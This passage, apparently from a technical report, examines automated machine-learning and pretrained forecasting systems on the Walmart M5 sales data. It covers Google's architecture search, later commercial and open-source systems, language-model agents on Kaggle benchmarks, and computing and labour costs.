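Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, entered a system that designed its own neural network for the Walmart data. The system finished 138th. Liang and Lu wrote in December 2020 that it was meant to run without human intervention, work for most forecasting tasks, and match models that people had built for one particular task. The patent application *Automated Machine Learning for Time Series Prediction* (Liang, Huang and Lu, 2022) gives a fuller technical account. It describes example versions of the system, so the M5 entry may have differed in some details.

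### From sales history to forecast

The system first cuts each sales history into training examples by sliding a window along it. It treats the earlier part of each window as known history and the later part as the future to forecast. In one version, the first 75% of the window is history. For M5, a 112-day window would give 84 days of history and 28 days to forecast. If the window moved a week at a time, a product with 1,941 days of data would yield 262 examples.

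The next step deals with missing values. The M5 data have no price for weeks when a store did not sell a product. Google's system fills these gaps with a trainable vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, so the network can learn what a missing price usually means for sales. Using zero instead would make the product look free, and using the average price would make it look as if the store were selling it as usual.

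Each candidate network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the data for each past day into a vector. The network combines these vectors into a summary of the history, and the decoder uses the summary to forecast a future day. To forecast sales of the model-aeroplane kit on Saturday 28 May, the decoder could also use the kit's identifiers, its price that week and any special event. It would forecast the other 27 days in the same way. In the patent's version, the network forecasts each day directly, without using its own forecasts as input.

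### Searching for a network

Google's engineers wrote a menu of components, and the software looked for a good combination. The menu included:

- attention, which gives each past day a weight that depends on the day to forecast. For example, a network can learn to give more weight to past Mondays when it forecasts a Monday;
- dilated convolution. A convolution applies the same few weights at every point in a series, for example to combine each day with the day before. A dilated convolution skips days. Five layers that look back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days cover 32 days in total, and *Optimizing Time Series Forecasting Architectures* (2024) notes that this extends a network's reach without much extra computation;
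- gating, which multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes, so that it can let information through on some days and block it on others;
- skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, so that the network can keep information the layer would have lost;
- feature transformations, which change the inputs before they reach the network, for example by rescaling sales so that fast-selling and slow-selling products cover a similar range.

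The software also chose settings such as the number of layers. Liang and colleagues list an example menu:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Type of network for the sequence | Recurrent, convolutional and others |
| How to mark each day's position | Two methods |
| Size of the attention layer | 64, 128, 256 or 512 |
| Number of layers | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Width of each layer | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Rescale signals between layers (batch normalisation) | Yes or no |
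| Use known information about future days | Yes or no |
| Add a gate to the output | Yes or no |
| Share of units to switch off at random in training | 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 or 50% |
| Give outputs their own final layers | Yes or no |
| Number of those final layers | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Width of those final layers | 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 |

Even with only the two named network types, this menu has 307,200 combinations. About half are duplicates, because the last two choices don't matter if the outputs share their final layers. Training all of them would take far too long, so the software needs a search method.

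One method in the patent imitates evolution. It begins with 200 random networks. In each round, the software picks 50 of them at random and uses the best of those as the parent. It changes one of the parent's settings, perhaps from two layers to three, then trains the new network and tests it on held-back data. The new network can then replace the worst of the 200. The best network overall is the parent in only about a quarter of the rounds, which keeps the search from concentrating on one design too early. After about 1,000 rounds, the software would have tried some 1,200 networks, less than 1% of the combinations.

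The patent's other method is reinforcement learning, in which a second program proposes settings and receives a reward when the resulting network forecasts well. Liang and Lu don't say which method the M5 entry used. The search took two hours on 500 processors.

The system then combines the forecasts of the best networks, for example the best five. Liang and Lu say that the variety among these networks made the forecasts more reliable, but they give no measurements. An evolutionary search could easily produce five networks that differ in only one or two settings and make much the same errors, in which case averaging their forecasts would help little. The M5 winner's six forecasts were more deliberately varied.

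### Forecasting products that rarely sell

For each future day, the network predicts both a sales value and the chance that sales will be above zero, and the system combines the two. If the value means expected sales on a day with at least one sale, the natural way to combine them is to multiply:

expected sales = chance of any sale × expected sales if there is one

Suppose the network predicts a 30% chance that the aeroplane kit will sell on a Saturday, and average sales of 1.4 units if it does. The forecast is 0.30 × 1.4, or 0.42. For a Tuesday, a 15% chance and 1.2 units give 0.18. Different factors can affect the two parts. A price cut might raise Saturday's chance to 45% but leave the 1.4 unchanged, since few people want a second kit. The forecast would rise to 0.63.

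Liang and Lu don't give their formula, and a different one could do badly. If the value were already an average over all days, including those without sales, multiplying it by the chance of a sale would count the zeros twice. For the kit's original fortnight, this would reduce the correct average of 0.29 to 0.29 × 0.21, or about 0.06. Forecasting zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50% would be even worse, because the kit's forecast would probably be zero every day. The total squared error over the fortnight is 4.9 for a forecast of 0.29, 5.6 for 0.06 and 6 for zero.

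The M5 winner instead handled zeros by training with the Tweedie loss, which needs only one prediction per day. No published test compares the two approaches within Google's system.

### From rank to score

Google's entry came 138th of 5,558 on Kaggle's final leaderboard, in the top 2.5% and within the range for a silver medal. Liang and Lu don't report its WRMSSE. The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, counted 106 teams that beat ES_bu by more than 10% and 249 that beat it by more than 5%, so Google's entry must have beaten it by between 5% and 10%. The winner's WRMSSE was 0.151 lower than ES_bu's.

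| | If 10% better than ES_bu | If 5% better than ES_bu |
|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE | 0.671 × 0.90 = 0.604 | 0.671 × 0.95 = 0.637 |
| Error compared with the winner | 0.604 ÷ 0.520, about 16% more | 0.637 ÷ 0.520, about 23% more |
| Share of the gap between ES_bu and the winner that it closed | 0.067 ÷ 0.151, about 44% | 0.034 ÷ 0.151, about 22% |

Google's true score is probably nearer the better end, because 138th place is much closer to 106th than to 249th. If scores worsened evenly between 106th and 249th, Google's would be about 0.61.

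This inference from the rank has one small weakness, because the organisers counted 5,507 teams, 51 fewer than Kaggle. If at least 32 of those 51 had finished ahead of Google, the entry would have been among the organisers' 106 best and scored better than 0.604. That seems very unlikely, since the 51 teams made up less than 1% of the field.

Google's entry did clearly worse than the leading hand-tailored ones. The 50th team scored 0.576, and even at the better end of the estimate, Google's error was about 5% higher than that team's. But Google did better than many simpler hand-built entries, including btrotta's short LightGBM script, which finished a little behind it. That script still contained several judgements about the data. For example, btrotta left December out of the training period because of Christmas, and avoided recursive forecasting after deciding that its good results on past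 data were a coincidence.

Avoiding recursive forecasting was a good choice for that month. With a single LightGBM model, Ma and Fildes scored 0.510 using direct forecasting and 0.660 using recursive forecasting. Google's estimated score falls between the two.

Google's rank is also based on only one month. Ma and Fildes report that the fourth-placed team's method scored 0.535 in the test month but 0.613 in the month before, and between 0.509 and 0.656 in three earlier periods. The team had not expected to place so high. Some months are harder for every method, so the gap between two methods probably varies less than either method's score. But Google's entry might have finished dozens of places higher or lower in another month, and nobody has published its forecasts for any other month.

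### Tests on three earlier contests

Liang and Lu also tried the system on data from three older Kaggle contests: Rossmann (sales at a chain of drugstores), Web Traffic (visits to Wikipedia pages) and Favorita (sales at a grocery retailer). On average, it beat 92% of what they call hand-crafted models. This is evidence that the system wasn't suited only to Walmart, since the same pipeline handled both shop sales and web traffic.

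However, beating 92% of entrants doesn't mean that the system did better than a simple automatic method. In M5, a team that beat exactly 92% of the others would have come about 440th, just behind ES_bu, which is such a method. In the other three contests, a team at that percentile might have beaten one.

The older contests, Rossmann in 2015 and Favorita in 2017, were also over, and some of the best entrants had explained their methods in public. LenzDu's *5th Place Solution of Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting* describes an average of three models: gradient-boosted trees, a convolutional network and a recurrent encoder-decoder. Each would have placed in the top 1% by itself. Google's engineers could therefore have known that such networks suited the Favorita data before they wrote their menu. Liang and Lu don't say whether they used these data sets while developing the system. M5 is the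 stronger test because nobody outside the organising team knew the final month's sales when the entries closed.

### How much "competitive" covers

Liang and Lu conclude that the system achieved "competitive performance against hand-crafted models". The M5 results support this for the typical Kaggle entry, since the system finished ahead of about 97% of the field and beat all 24 of the organisers' benchmarks. But its error was 16% to 23% above the winner's, which is too large a gap for the claim to hold against the best hand-tailored entries. Liang and Lu also say that demand forecasts need to become 10% to 20% more accurate to cut a company's stock by 5% and raise its revenue by 2% to 3%. By that standard, an improvement of 5% to 10% over a free benchmark is fairly modest.

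We also have only Google's word that nobody intervened. M5 teams submitted forecasts, so the organisers could not see how an ordinary entrant had made them. *AutoML Meets Time Series Regression* (Xu, Tu and Guyon, 2021) describes another contest, which ruled out manual intervention by making entrants submit code that then had to work across many data sets. There is no particular reason to doubt Google's account, but Liang and Lu don't say how many times they ran the system during the contest, or whether a person or the software chose the submission that counted.

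The menu contained a lot of human design. In *Google AutoML for forecasting*, bcrestel (2021) calls the separate prediction for zeros a hand-crafted feature and questions whether hiding manual work inside a pipeline makes it automated. That criticism is a little too broad. Many retailers have products that rarely sell, so a general forecasting system should be able to handle zeros.

The timing of this addition matters more. If the engineers added this part after seeing how many zeros the Walmart data contained, rather than before March 2020, that would have been partly tailoring. Liang and Lu don't give the date.

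Three of the four main developers (Da Huang, Yifeng Lu and Quoc Le) had worked on Google's earlier automated system for tables of data, according to Google Research's *An End-to-End AutoML Solution for Tabular Data at KaggleDays*. The patent's name for the decoder, "AutoML Table DNN", suggests that they reused part of that earlier system.

Google's system automated more than most of those that Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed, since it covered all five stages of their pipeline, at least in part. But every model on its published list was a neural network, so the search could not have found a gradient-boosted tree model, however long it ran. That may have lowered Google's placing, but it can't fully explain it, because the third-placed team also used only neural networks.

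Google later planned to add a hand-designed model to its commercial AutoML forecasting service. Google Research's *Recent advances in deep long-horizon forecasting* (2023) presents the model, a simple encoder-decoder called TiDE. On benchmarks for forecasting far ahead, TiDE was more accurate than Transformer-based networks and five to ten times faster.

Google published neither its code nor, more importantly, an ablation test, so we don't know how much the search contributed. A useful test would run the same pipeline with one sensible network and no search, and again with five networks picked at random from the menu. If either version also scored about 0.61, the credit would belong to the people who wrote the menu. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for Forecasting* lets customers restrict the search or skip it, which Google says can make results more stable and shorten training. This suggests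 that the search isn't always worth running, but it doesn't show how much the search helped in M5.

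## How later automated systems did on the same data

### A separate search for each product in each store

After the contest, Microsoft tested its AutoML software on the M5 data. In *Automated Machine Learning on the M5 Forecasting Competition*, the company's eric-t-wright (2021) reports that the software, with nearly default settings, did better than 99% of the entries. This was a better result than that of Liang and Lu's system at Google, which placed 138th.

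The software treated each of the 30,490 product-store series as a separate job. For each one it:

1. made features from the data, including an estimate of the product's weekly sales pattern;
2. tried several types of model with different settings;
3. tested them on past data in time order and kept the best, which could be a weighted average of several models.

The available methods included exponential smoothing, ARIMA with explanatory variables, naive forecasts, linear regression, tree models such as random forests, and Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook. The software selected which to try using collaborative filtering, a technique behind many shopping recommendations. If some models have performed similarly on two data sets, another model that suits the first will probably suit the second.

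Two-thirds of the chosen models were ensembles, which average the forecasts of several models. The rest were split about evenly between single statistical models and single machine-learning models. Tree models had the largest share overall, but the software also used linear and naive models for many products. The calendar and the weekly pattern had the most effect on the forecasts. Among the inputs the organisers supplied, price mattered most.

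eric-t-wright doesn't give a WRMSSE, but the rank implies one. Beating 99% of some 5,500 teams means finishing around 55th, and the 50th team scored 0.576. Microsoft's score was therefore about 0.58 or lower (or about 0.59, if the company rounded up from 98.5%). That is about 14% better than ES_bu and probably better than Google's entry, but the error is still about 12% higher than the winner's. Microsoft also ran its test when the answers were already public, whereas Google had to forecast an unknown month.

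This score is surprisingly good for a system without cross-learning, because Makridakis and colleagues found that essentially all of the top 50 entries used it. Microsoft's model for the aeroplane kit, for example, learned only from the kit's own sales in one store.

Microsoft's models may have benefited from prices, events and SNAP days, which ES_bu could not use. Events and SNAP days improved top-down exponential smoothing by 6%, and a similar gain would lower ES_bu's error from 0.671 to about 0.63. It may also have helped that the software looked for a weekly pattern in every series. Missing that pattern seems to have ruined the organisers' bottom-up ARIMA forecasts. Averaging several models probably helped too.

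The month may have been favourable too. Ma and Fildes's separate regressions, which also lacked cross-learning, scored between 0.592 and 0.852 over five periods, so a score of 0.58 in a single month is just below that range.

Cross-learning may also have been less necessary than it appears from the leaderboard. Many entrants started from the same public notebooks, which already used it, so it was popular among the leaders partly because of copying. In Zhao and Abolghasemi's test, separate models slightly beat a single pooled model at the product-store level, but they did not beat models grouped by product.

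eric-t-wright suggests that sales patterns may vary widely between stores and products, since independent models did so well. But Microsoft would have had to run the same software on pooled data to find out, and it might have scored better still.

### Amazon Forecast against two statistical methods

Another commercial system, Amazon Forecast, did far worse. Nixtla's *Amazon's AutoML vs open source statistical methods* compares it with StatsForecast, Nixtla's own free software library. Nixtla therefore had an interest in the outcome, but it published the code and the forecasts.

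Amazon Forecast received the sales histories and explanatory variables. For each series, it chose a combination of six algorithms, ranging from ARIMA and exponential smoothing to neural networks such as DeepAR+. *A Flexible Forecasting Stack* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the service also handles tuning, tests on past data and the computers it runs on, and can add holidays and weather. Customisation is limited so that people without forecasting expertise can use the service.

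The other side, Nixtla, used only past sales. It forecast each series with automatically selected exponential smoothing and with a version of the Theta method, which removes the weekly pattern, fits two lines to what remains and combines them. It then averaged the two forecasts and set negative values to zero. Both sides forecast the product-store series and added up the results.

| Level | Amazon Forecast | StatsForecast |
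|---|---|---|
| 1 (total) | 1.912 | 0.424 |
| 3 (store) | 1.736 | 0.581 |
| 7 (state and department) | 1.819 | 0.651 |
| 9 (store and department) | 1.619 | 0.725 |
| 10 (product) | 1.156 | 1.009 |
| 11 (product and state) | 1.013 | 0.968 |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| All levels | 1.618 | 0.670 |

Amazon Forecast took 4.1 hours and StatsForecast took 14.3 minutes. Nixtla's exponential smoothing alone scored 0.672, almost exactly the same as ES_bu, the organisers' best benchmark.

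The two systems were equally accurate for individual products in individual stores, but Amazon's error on total sales was more than four times as large. The likely reason is that Nixtla requested the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles from Amazon Forecast and scored the 50th, the median. A thousand products like the aeroplane kit would sell about 286 units a day in total, but the median forecast for each would be zero, so the forecasts would add up to zero.

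This comparison is therefore weak evidence about Amazon's models. WRMSSE penalises median forecasts even at the product-store level, so Amazon's forecasts of average sales might well have beaten StatsForecast there. The result shows how badly an automated service can do when the user requests the wrong type of forecast. Someone who understood the scoring could have avoided most of the harm to the score by choosing a different output, but the service is meant for people who may not know to do this.

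### Averaging instead of searching

Amazon also develops *AutoGluon-TimeSeries*, a free AutoML library for forecasting (Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues, 2023). It trains a varied set of statistical and machine-learning models and combines them, and users can produce forecasts with three lines of code.

AutoGluon-TimeSeries relies more on averaging different kinds of model than on search, unlike Google's M5 system. Its developers tuned the default settings to work reasonably well on most data. Amazon's earlier system, from 2017, made users set the weights of the average by hand, which took a lot of trial and error. The new library also automatically ensures that training data comes from an earlier period than test data, which people new to forecasting often get wrong.

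Shchur and colleagues tested the library on 29 data sets. It beat a range of other methods, and often beat the best combination of earlier methods chosen in hindsight. They don't give a WRMSSE for the Walmart data, so we can't place the library on the M5 leaderboard. Like the M5 winner, it relies more on averaging than on tuning.

### Forecasting without training on Walmart's sales

AutoML software still has to train models for each new data set. A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that has already been trained on a large collection of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and weather. It has learned common patterns such as weekly cycles and trends, so it can forecast from a user's sales history without further training. Users can also train it a little further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning.

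This removes many of the decisions that M5 teams made by hand. Nobody has to construct features, group the series or search for settings.

#### AME-TS

*AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting model from Amazon. The researchers left the M5 data out of pretraining and used about 3.5 million other series with 18 billion observations.

The network cuts a sales history into short pieces. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece to two of them. Different experts can then specialise in different kinds of series.

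In most networks of this type, the experts' specialities depend partly on chance. AME-TS guides them with four properties of each series: how regular it is, how seasonal, how strong its trend is, and how often its values repeat. The formula for the last property, which Wang and colleagues call sparsity, is:

sparsity = 1 − (number of different values ÷ number of days)

The aeroplane kit has only three different daily values (0, 1 and 2) in its 14 days, so its sparsity is 1 − 3/14, or 0.79. During training, a penalty encourages the router to send such series to the experts meant for sparse data. On a benchmark of 97 other forecasting tasks, the smallest version of AME-TS had 8% lower error than the same network without this guidance.

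For M5, the researchers first used a medium-sized version without fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on Walmart's sales, with the day of the week as an extra input. The table compares both results with those of the winner and ES_bu.

| Level | ES_bu | Winner | AME-TS, not trained on M5 | AME-TS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (average) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 7 (state and department) | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.620 | 0.521 |
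| 8 (store and category) | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.684 | 0.579 |
| 10 (product) | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| 11 (product and state) | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.860 | 0.781 |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.765 |
| All levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.613 | 0.506 |

Without any training on Walmart data, AME-TS scored 9% better than ES_bu and probably about the same as Google's entry. After fine-tuning, it beat the winner by 3% without using prices, events or SNAP days. Its lead came entirely from levels 10 to 12, where its error was 13% to 22% lower than the winner's, while it did worse than the winner on the totals.

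It is hard to believe that those product-level scores come from better forecasting. The best product-store score among the top 50 teams was 0.875, and most of the remaining error on slow-selling products is chance. AME-TS is also trained on absolute errors, which favor forecasts that are too low for such products. A difference in the days tested or in the scoring seems more likely to explain most of the gain, and Wang and colleagues don't say which 28 days they forecast. If the fine-tuned model had only matched the winner at levels 10 to 12, its overall score would have been about 0.546, just behind sixth place.

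The method may also have had more freedom than the M5 teams. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on series from all 12 levels in equal proportion, which suggests that it forecast total sales directly, whereas M5 scored teams' totals only as sums of their product forecasts. They partly credit the winner's strength at the higher levels to a step that reconciled forecasts across levels, but the winner simply added up the product forecasts.

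#### TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral

Other pretrained models did much worse on the same products. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared the LightGBM model they had tuned by automatic search with three of them: Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, and Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. None of the three was trained on M5 for this test. The scores are averages over the four 28-day periods from November 2015 to February 2016.

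| Model | WRMSSE |
|---|---|
| LightGBM with searched settings | 0.697 |
| TimesFM | 0.964 |
| TimesFM with prices and events | 0.982 |
| Timestral | 0.988 |
| Timestral with prices and events | 1.038 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.146 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (trained on M5, not tuned) | 1.155 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.184 |

These months were harder to forecast than the M5 test month, probably because they included Christmas. Seasonal naive scored 1.146 here but 0.847 in the contest. TimesFM's error was 38% higher than LightGBM's, and Chronos-Bolt did slightly worse than repeating the previous week. On forecasts 364 days ahead, TimesFM scored 1.708 and Chronos-Bolt 1.843, against 1.064 for seasonal naive and 0.839 for LightGBM.

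The problem again seems to be in the totals. Iyer and Dabbeeru forecast each product in each store and added up the results. When they included TimesFM, with prices and events, in their average of LightGBM and a neural network, the product-store score improved slightly, from 0.836 to 0.832, but the overall score worsened from 0.658 to 0.729.

Part of the problem is converting a pretrained model's output into one number per day. Iyer and Dabbeeru used TimesFM's mean because its median forecasts added up to far less than M5's actual totals. For Chronos-Bolt, they averaged the percentiles the model provides. This can also make forecasts too low, because a few percentiles may miss the rare days with high sales. For the aeroplane kit, the nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th are seven zeros and two ones, which average 0.22, but the kit sells an average of 0.29 a day.

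M5 is an especially bad case for this. Iyer and Dabbeeru found no sales on 56% of the product-store days they forecast for M5, compared with 20% for the grocery retailer Favorita. TimesFM did much better on Favorita than on M5, though its error of 0.518 was still higher than LightGBM's 0.448. On a data set of weekly breakfast-food sales, TimesFM slightly beat the tuned LightGBM model when it was given prices and promotions.

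This may also explain why AME-TS scored so much better than TimesFM without training. Walmart's total sales are a smooth series with a strong weekly pattern, which a pretrained network should handle well. If AME-TS forecast that series directly, it avoided adding up 30,490 small biases. A company using a pretrained model could also forecast its total sales directly, then divide them among its products. Nobody has tested this explanation by having both models forecast the same days both ways, directly from the total and by adding up product forecasts.

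#### Ordinary neural networks and the winner's own system

Yang, Cao and Liu (2025), in *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling*, found the same pattern with Chronos, from which Amazon derived Chronos-Bolt. Chronos scored 0.945 at the product-store level but 3.193 on total sales, and 2.436 overall. TEMPO, another pretrained model, scored 0.971 overall.

The best automated result in these later tests came from DeepAR, a much older network from 2017. It scored 0.556 with minimal tuning, which would have put it comfortably in the top 50. The third-placed team in 2020 used a modified version of it.

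Yang and colleagues then trained each network separately by store, by category within each store and by department within each store, and averaged the three versions. These were the same groupings the M5 winner chose by hand.

| System | One model for all series | Average of three groupings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.556 | 0.523 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 0.700 | 0.621 |
| Simple neural network | 0.698 | 0.660 |
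| TEMPO | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Chronos | 2.436 | 2.205 |

The grouping helped every network, and DeepAR then matched the 0.523 that Yang and colleagues got when they reran the winning system. A program could easily train the three versions, but here it used a method that a person had found on the same data.

The lowest M5 score in these studies, 0.499, came from averaging the winning system with PatchTST. PatchTST was much less accurate by itself, but its errors differed enough from those of the LightGBM models that averaging cut the error on total sales from 0.201 to 0.146. This is a good reason to use both kinds of model, but the improvement can't be credited to automation alone, since half of the combination is the hand-tailored entry.

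#### The same question in the fourth M competition

*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 1,000 monthly series from the fourth M competition, which had no series with many zeros. It includes TimesFM-3, a newer version of Google's model, and the published forecasts of the ten best entries from 2018. It scores each method by its error relative to that of a simple seasonal benchmark, which scores 1.

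Four of the 2018 entries beat every pretrained model. The best of them, a method that weights standard forecasts according to the features of each series, scored 0.831, and the competition's winner scored 0.848. TimesFM-3 did about as well as the good specialised methods of 2018, without any tuning for each series. However, a statistical test could not distinguish ten of the 22 methods compared from the best.

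So slow-selling products don't fully explain the gap between pretrained models and the best hand-built entries. But the gap is much smaller on those monthly series than on M5, and a company with smooth sales data and no forecasters might reasonably accept it.

### What people still had to decide

Even with data that the organisers had already put in order, somebody still had to make choices for each system.

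| System | Score on M5 data | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AutoML | About 0.58 | Decided to run a separate job for each series |
| Amazon Forecast | 1.618 | Supplied the explanatory variables and chose which percentile to use |
| StatsForecast | 0.670 | Picked two methods and told the software to look for a seven-day pattern |
| AME-TS, not trained on M5 | 0.613 | Chose the version of the model |
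| AME-TS, fine-tuned | 0.506 | Added the weekday, balanced the 12 levels and set the length of training |
| DeepAR, three groupings | 0.523 | Chose the groups |
| TimesFM | 0.964 (winter months) | Chose the mean after seeing that the median was too low |
| LightGBM with searched settings | 0.697 (winter months) | Designed the features, the menu of changes and the rule for keeping one |

Most of these systems took little work compared with the months that the leading M5 teams put in. Microsoft's team changed almost no settings, and Nixtla's program for StatsForecast is a few lines long. But a small choice can matter more than the whole search for a model. For example, choosing the median probably lowered Amazon Forecast's accuracy by far more than the gap between first place and ES_bu.

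These choices also take knowledge that buyers of automated software may lack. Someone has to notice that the product forecasts add up to far too little and work out why. Software could check for this quite easily by comparing the sum of its forecasts with recent total sales, as the fifth-placed M5 team did using a rule.

### Agents that build the forecasting system

Language-model agents could take over some of these decisions. An agent reads a description of the task, writes and runs code, checks the score and revises its approach. It isn't limited to a fixed set of options, so it could in principle read about WRMSSE, find that its forecast totals are too low and switch from forecasting the median to forecasting the mean.

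Language models already do some of this work under supervision. Iyer and Dabbeeru chose the questions, data and methods, used Anthropic's Claude to write and test code, run analyses and draft text, and checked the results.

There seems to be no published M5 score for an agent working alone. The nearest evidence comes from other forecasting data and other Kaggle contests. *Empowering Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Agents* (2025) describes an agent that tries to improve the training data instead of the model. Its errors were 6% lower than those of existing systems, but only on one set of traffic data, and its developers call the study preliminary.

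Results on Kaggle contests are more impressive. MLE-Bench, a test from OpenAI, scores agents on 75 past competitions against the human leaderboards. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of them and gold medals in 22.67%. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions, with one attempt at each. Its developers picked the seven from an easier part of MLE-Bench to get a mix of difficulties. The competitions covered images, text, audio and tables of data.

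A medal in M5 would not mean much, because Kaggle gives bronze to the top 10% of teams in a contest of that size. ES_bu, which runs automatic exponential smoothing on every series and adds up the results, beat 92.5% of teams, so an agent could have won a medal with that method alone. Gold is a better test, since it would have required a place in about the top 20, ahead of where Microsoft's software probably finished.

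People also do a good deal of work before these agents start. MLE-Bench supplies a written task, prepared data and a metric to optimise. The full title of *EurekAgent* credits "Agent Environment Engineering", meaning that people design the tools, files and limits the agent works with.

*TemporalBench* (2026) found that this surrounding software made a very large difference in one of two forecasting tasks on FreshRetailNet, a retail data set. It tested the same language model, Qwen-Plus, alone and in several agent systems. In that task, an agent system called CAMEL had a success rate of 100%, while three other systems and the model alone had rates between 4.6% and 8.6%. In the other task, none of them, including CAMEL, exceeded 4.6%.

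Those failure rates are too high for any unsupervised use in a shop. They are weaker evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026, because the best current language models are much stronger than Qwen-Plus. M5 would be a poor test of newer agents, because the winning code has been public for years and an agent may reproduce it from its training data. A new retail contest with unpublished sales data, open to agents and people on the same terms, would be much more informative.

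## What the forecasts cost in computing and labour

According to the University of Nicosia, one aim of M5 was to weigh gains in accuracy against the extra complexity and cost of newer methods, but cost was not part of the contest's score. The available cost figures come from a few competitors and from researchers who later reran some of the methods, and they don't all measure the same thing.

A forecasting system has four main costs:

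- searching for a design, which includes testing features, models and settings on past data;
- training the final models;
- producing each new forecast with the trained models;
- human time, to prepare the data, make choices and check the results.

Wellens and colleagues note that a company typically runs the search once, retrains its models whenever it updates them with new data or products, and produces forecasts every day or week.

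### Google's search and the winning entry

Google's search used 500 processors for two hours, or 1,000 CPU-hours, which Liang and Lu call moderate. That figure covers the search and probably most of the final training, since the software has to train each candidate network to test it. The figure leaves out the engineers' work and any earlier runs.

Lokad, a company that sells forecasting software and competed in M5, gives a much lower figure. It reports that the "first placed team" in the companion contest, on ranges of sales, needed "a couple hours" on a workstation with 20 processors, or about 40 CPU-hours. By that figure, Google's system used 25 times as much computing as that team's, but Lokad was describing the time to run the prediction, which may not include training. The figure also doesn't cover YeonJun In, who won the accuracy contest with a different system.

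Wellens and colleagues provide better evidence on In's system, finding that one of its recursive store models took 10 to 20 minutes to train on a server with 48 processor cores. Because In and Jung's method averages six forecasts for every series, Wellens and colleagues treat its 220 models as equivalent to 60 store models.

| Basis | Minutes per store model | Cores | CPU-hours for 60 models |
|---|---|---|---|
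| Measured, fastest | 10 | 48 | 480 |
| Measured, slowest | 20 | 48 | 960 |
| Assumed, with better-optimised code | 10 | 32 | 320 |

One full training of the winning system appears to have taken somewhat less computing than Google's whole search. These estimates are rough, and the measured ones are probably too high, because training rarely keeps 48 cores fully busy.

One full training does not include the winner's experiments, however. Training all 220 models for each of the winner's four validation windows and once more for the final forecast would take 1,600 to 4,800 CPU-hours, not counting any ideas the winner tried and dropped. Across both M5 contests, entrants submitted more than 100,000 forecasts, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page, or about 16 per team. The hand-tailored entry may well have used more computing than the automated one.

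| Figure | Search | Final training | New forecast | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1,000 CPU-hours | Yes, one run | Probably | Not stated | No |
| Companion contest's winner, about 40 CPU-hours | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| M5 winner, about 320 to 960 CPU-hours | No | Yes | No | No |

The computing was inexpensive. Wellens and colleagues quote a 2021 cloud price of $0.79 an hour for 32 processors, or about 2.5 cents per CPU-hour. At that price, Google's search would have cost about $25, the winner's final training $8 to $24, and five full trainings less than $120, which is less than most analysts earn in a day.

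### Human time

Liang and Lu say that many of the competitive models took months of manual effort. That is plausible for a contest that lasted almost four months, but there seem to be no published records of the hours teams worked.

Some good entries needed much less code than others. btrotta's short script, which finished just behind Google's entry, used features described as "mainly common sense". A short script can still take a long time to get right, and btrotta relied partly on other people's work, including a discussion in the contest's forum that informed the decision to avoid recursive forecasting.

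Google's system also took a lot of labour. Liang and Lu name four main team members and thank 11 other people. Building it for a single data set would take far more labour than one student working for four months. The effort makes sense only because Google can reuse the system on many data sets.

### Training part of the winning system faster

Wellens and colleagues reduced the training time of the winner's ten recursive store models by 23% to 26%. They used transfer learning, which means reusing what one model has learned in another model. They did this in three steps:

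1. They trained one model for each of the three states, using a random sample about as large as one store's data.
2. They copied each state's model to all the stores in that state.
3. They kept the questions in each tree but recalculated the values at the ends of its branches, using the store's own sales from the past year.

For example, the California model might add 0.05 units to the forecast if the model-aeroplane kit's price is below 85% of its highest price. The third step keeps this condition but might change the addition to 0.02 for a store whose customers care less about discounts. Finding good conditions is the slowest part of training, so reusing them saves time.

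Replacing ten full trainings with three would cut training time by 70%, but the third step used up most of that saving. Without that step, training was about 70% faster but the forecasts were 5% less accurate. Adding it brought overall accuracy back to about the original's level, with forecasts up to 4.8% better at some aggregation levels, mostly the higher ones, and up to 1% worse at others.

Wellens and colleagues expect larger time savings for retailers with more stores in each state. But if three full trainings plus ten adjustments take 75% as long as ten full trainings, each adjustment takes about 45% as long as a full training. The time saved therefore could not exceed about 55%, even with hundreds of stores per state, unless adjustment became faster. It could probably be made faster, because the LightGBM function they used for it was slow and needed three times as much memory as ordinary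 training.

### How often to retrain

A company can save more computing time by retraining its models less often. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested this with eight cross-learned models on the M5 products. The test period lasted almost a year, and each model forecast the next 28 days from successive days within it. Zanotti compared retraining every week, every two weeks, every month and at longer intervals with never retraining.

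Even without any retraining, the error in forecasts of average sales rose by less than 5% for every model except CatBoost, another gradient-boosted tree model. Errors in forecasts of the range of likely sales rose slightly more, by up to 5% or 6%.

A model that isn't retrained keeps the same rules for turning inputs into a forecast, but it still receives the latest sales. If the aeroplane kit starts to sell faster, its recent average rises and so does the forecast.

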